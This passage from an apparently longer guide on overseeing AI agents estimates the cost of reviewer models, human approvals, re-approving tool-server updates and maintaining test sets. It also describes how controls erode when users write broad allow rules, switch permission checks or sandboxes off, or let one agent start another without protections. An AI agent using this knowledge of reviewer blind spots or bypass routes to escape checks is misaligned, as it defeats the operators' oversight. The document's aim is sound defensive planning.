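The financial cost is also modest. AgentBouncer's reviews cost $0.0036 per task, or about 0.05 cents per decision. A 20-second approval by an employee whose time costs $40 an hour costs 22 cents, more than 400 times as much. A reviewer model that reads a long conversation would cost more than AgentBouncer's, but probably still far less than a person.

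A cheap filter in front of an expensive reviewer can lower the cost further. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives the condition under which it does:

```text
cost of filter < (1 − share of calls passed on) × cost of full review
```

Anthropic's fast filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary coding calls for full review, so it saves money if running it on a call costs less than 91.5% of a full review. If it flagged 60% of an office agent's calls, it would have to cost less than 40% of a full review. These thresholds exclude the cost of dangerous calls that the filter allows, which the company pays for later under incident response.

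Staff time costs more than model calls when people review whole sessions. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate that three people who each score the same 100 five-minute conversations need about 35 hours a week in total, while two model calls per conversation cost a few dollars a week. It proposes keeping people for the two most contentious of eight criteria and for a 10% sample of the rest.

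A company can also hide the cost by giving each reviewer too much to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load. When requests exceed that limit, the company has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

### A year with 50 tool servers

Suppose a company connects its agents to 50 tool servers, each with a new release every two weeks, or 1,300 releases a year. Ameur and colleagues counted changes in 228 pairs of successive releases of popular third-party servers. Dividing their counts by 228 and multiplying by 1,300 gives a rough yearly workload. The last column assumes two minutes per re-approval.

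| Rule | Count in the sample | Per release | Per year | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 1,895 | 8.3 | 10,800 | 360 |
| Pin only the input schema | 1,110 | 4.9 | 6,300 | 211 |
| SchemaCaps | 605 | 2.7 | 3,450 | 115 |

SchemaCaps requires re-approval only when an update may give the agent more authority. This saves 245 hours compared with pinning whole definitions, but it means nobody reviews reworded descriptions.

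These numbers are illustrative. A few packages account for most of the changes. The researchers also took at most 20 releases per package, so two compared releases may have several others between them. Counting all those changes together would probably make the estimate per release too high. The choice of servers matters even more. For the official reference servers in the same study, the same calculation gives about 420 re-approvals a year with full pinning and 150 with SchemaCaps. A company should therefore count the changes in its own servers for a month or two before planning staffing.

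All of those servers run on the user's computer. Liu and colleagues found that remotely hosted servers change the arguments of existing tools more often than servers installed as packages, which mostly change descriptions or add new tools. A company that uses mostly remote services may therefore get a different mix of questions.

To complete the budget, suppose the agents make 10,000 calls on each of 250 working days, a model reviews every call, and an hour of staff time costs $40. The 0.4% false-block rate comes from Anthropic's first test of auto mode, and the share of blocks that reach a person, three in seven, comes from OpenAI's snapshot. The number of approvals and the figures for testing, logs and incidents are assumptions.

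| Item | Quantity | Each | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews by a model | 2.5 million | 0.05 cents | $1,250 |
| Approvals by a person | 12,500 | 20 seconds | $2,800 |
| False blocks that reach a person | 4,300 | 2 minutes | $5,700 |
| Re-approvals with SchemaCaps | 3,450 | 2 minutes | $4,600 |
| Testing | 50 servers | 5 hours | $10,000 |
| Log storage | 5 gigabytes | | Under $100 |
| Incident response | 6 incidents | 10 hours | $2,400 |

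The total is about $26,800 a year. Doubling the number of calls would add roughly $9,800, and doubling the number of servers would add roughly $14,600. Model reviews are among the smallest items, so a company that looks only at its token bill will badly underestimate the cost of oversight. The budget leaves out the cost of building the software and the money lost in incidents, which would exceed the year's total if the company made one mistaken payment of $30,000.

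With five servers and the same release rate, the lamp company would have about 345 re-approvals a year under SchemaCaps, or less than 12 hours of work.

### Keeping the reviewer and the tests up to date

A reviewer model needs a set of example calls with correct verdicts, and somebody has to maintain that set. At 20 seconds each, one person would need 34 hours to label the 6,122 examples that Cursor took from about 12 hours of sessions. Gomes and McPeak report that the developers had to relabel or rebuild the set whenever they changed the kinds of behaviour the reviewer should recognise, because the old labels reflected the old policy. If the lamp company began replacing broken lamps instead of refunding them, it would likewise have to change the label on many refunds from "allow" to "block".

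Cursor's developers also ran each example repeatedly to find verdicts that changed between runs. If a reviewer allows a certain dangerous call one time in ten, a single test has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and ten tests have a 65% chance. Repetition uses more model calls but requires no new labels.

An average can stay steady despite this instability. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that an identical rerun changed 21.2% of a model judge's individual outcomes but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The judge was comparing answers from two closely matched models, so a reviewer of tool calls may well be more consistent. Even so, a constant block rate doesn't show that the lamp company's reviewer would treat the same refund the same way twice.

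Sooner or later the company also has to replace the model. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the retired model fail. GitHub (2026) announced that it would withdraw several models from its Copilot assistant on 1 September, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had run auto mode's reviewer in March. Some individual subscribers could keep Sonnet 4.6.

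A newer model may judge differently in ways that are hard to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. One new version was more lenient. Another gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that five updates to models that scored essays did not shift their scoring in a consistent direction.

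Zhang and Yang recommend auditing about 200 calls before switching to a new model. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the operator can adjust the threshold. If the scores now rank the items in a different order, the operator has to score them again. If the new model no longer separates good from bad, the operator should not use it. For a reviewer of tool calls, 200 examples would be enough to expose a model that now allows everything, but too few to reliably expose a rise in the miss rate from 7% to 12%, which is only five more misses in 100 dangerous examples.

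Running a new policy alongside the current one is an inexpensive way to gather more evidence about it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes running a candidate policy in shadow, where it judges live requests without affecting them. The operator compares its verdicts with those of the active policy and promotes the candidate only if it meets set limits for security, usefulness, reliability and delay. The lamp company could test a new reviewer model this way. If the old and new models disagreed on 2% of 10,000 calls, a person could read all 200 disagreements in a little over an hour. The comparison would not reveal calls that both models judge wrongly, so the company would still need its labelled examples.

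Testing outside tools can be cheap if the tests are based on the release notes. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied ways of repairing programs after documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. With typical inputs, 41% of the wrong repairs passed the tests. Adding one input chosen to exercise the documented change cut this to 6.5%. Adding up to three inputs from a low-cost model that had read the release note cut it from 41% to 7%. The method was weaker against wrong repairs designed to look right, and about 17% of those still passed.

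The same approach works for a payments service that has a test mode. If the payments company announces that refunds under 10 euros will become store credit, the lamp company should test a refund of 9 euros instead of its usual 48. This doesn't help with changes the supplier never announces.

### How controls erode

Part of the work of oversight falls on the employee who answers the prompts, and she can often avoid it by switching them off. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Most of these rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

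Trębacz and colleagues observed much the same inside OpenAI. They found that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every `python` command and that other users switched to the mode without a sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its protections off.

The cost formula helps explain this. An allow rule lowers the cost of reviews immediately, while any rise in the cost of incidents comes later and usually falls on somebody else. If an employee of the lamp company permanently allows every payments tool, she saves 20 seconds per refund. If a refund then goes to the wrong Maria Keller, the company loses the money and the right Maria Keller has to wait for her refund.

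Charging for review gives users another reason to turn it off. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on its individual and team plans for the tokens that auto mode's reviewer uses, and planned to do the same for business customers.

People also tend to leave rules as they first wrote them, so a temporary exception can become permanent. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 74% of 6,145 configuration files for coding agents had at most two recorded versions. Some of the files may be new, so a short history is weak evidence of neglect. The paper also found that only 0.5% of the files declared explicit permissions, compared with 33% of the files that control automated jobs on GitHub.

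The figures all come from coding, where approval prompts are frequent and shell commands are hard to read. An office agent may produce fewer prompts, but users can still click "always allow" to avoid them. The lamp company can give every allow rule an owner and an expiry date, and check each month which calls each rule let through.

Narrow rules can also remove the approval prompts that tempt people to write broad ones. OpenAI advises Codex users to add narrow rules for common safe work, such as the command that runs a project's tests, and to study past sessions before changing the policy. If the lamp company's staff approve dozens of correct refunds under 20 euros every week, a rule allowing those refunds is safer than keeping the prompts until somebody allows all payments.

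### Ways to reduce the maintenance

Each way of saving work moves some of the cost to somebody else or gives up some protection:

| Measure | Who bears the cost | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer services | Staff who do the remaining work by hand | Useful functions, and oversight if staff connect unapproved tools instead |
| Narrower tools | Whoever maintains the selection | Flexibility when a job needs an unlisted tool |
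| Shared gateway | A central team | Separate checks by each team, so one mistake can affect every agent |
| Common registry | Whoever examines servers for everyone | A judgement based on its own data and uses |
| Delayed updates | Users who install first, and the company while it waits | Prompt fixes for known faults |

Removing a service is the simplest way to reduce upkeep, because nobody has to re-approve it, test it or manage its credentials any more. The lamp company's complaints agent doesn't need the calendar or the code host, so disconnecting them would cut its services from five to three without affecting its work on complaints.

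A company can save work on the services it keeps by allowing only the tools it needs. Kodwani and Vlasov (2026), in *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access*, note that an outside server may offer hundreds of tools when a job needs five. If a company blocks the rest, nobody has to approve changes to them. A company that uses 8 of a server's 40 tools would avoid four fifths of the re-approvals if the changes were evenly spread across the tools.

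Uber also fixes some arguments in advance, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*. The lamp company could fix the refund currency as euros. It could also have its gateway refuse any argument not on its own list, which would stop an agent from using a new `payout_account` before somebody reviewed it.

A shared gateway lets one approval cover many agents. DoorDash, the delivery company, has more than 200 tool servers behind its gateway, used by over 30 agents and services. If ten teams each reviewed changes to the same 50 servers, the 3,450 yearly re-approvals in the example would become 34,500. Security staff can also withdraw access in one place, and the teams that build agents no longer have to write their own login code.

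The central team takes on that work, and it may know less about refunds than the people who issue them. It also has to make the gateway convenient. Kodwani and Vlasov write that teams will bypass the gateway if they can't register tools themselves, and that registering a server at DoorDash takes minutes. Uber scans changes before they go live and applies stricter checks to third-party servers than to internal ones. Both accounts come from the companies that built the gateways, and neither gives the number of staff who run them. For a company with five services, building a gateway would probably cost more than it saves.

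Shared registries could spread the cost of inspection across many companies, but they would need a standard configuration file and a vulnerability database, and Majeed and colleagues point out that MCP servers have neither. The most common file name, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 30.7% of the projects that configured servers through a file. A scanner therefore can't easily list the servers a company uses and warn about the faulty ones, the way it can with ordinary code libraries. Until that changes, many companies will pay separately to find the same faults.

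Delaying updates gives others time to discover a malicious version. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks through software packages, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted such a delay. About two thirds of the general delays still in use were seven days long.

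Waiting seven days before installing a new version may not be enough. The OSV database listed the malicious version of `postmark-mcp` nine days after it appeared, so a company that waited a week and relied on that database would still have installed it.

*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that delaying updates also delays bug fixes and security patches. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that Java projects were already slow to adopt security fixes, and that automation shortened the delay without removing it. Urgent fixes should therefore be exempt from the cooldown. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* adds that the method relies on other people installing the new version first. This objection is fair if users discover most attacks only after being harmed, but weaker if security companies scan new packages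 before anyone installs them.

Waiting a week also doesn't reduce the number of re-approvals, because each release still arrives. Installing updates once a month would reduce the example's 1,300 updates to 600, because a tool that changed twice in a month would need only one review. Neither method works for a service that its owner hosts. The payments company updates its server for all customers at once, so the lamp company cannot stay on last week's version of `create_refund`.
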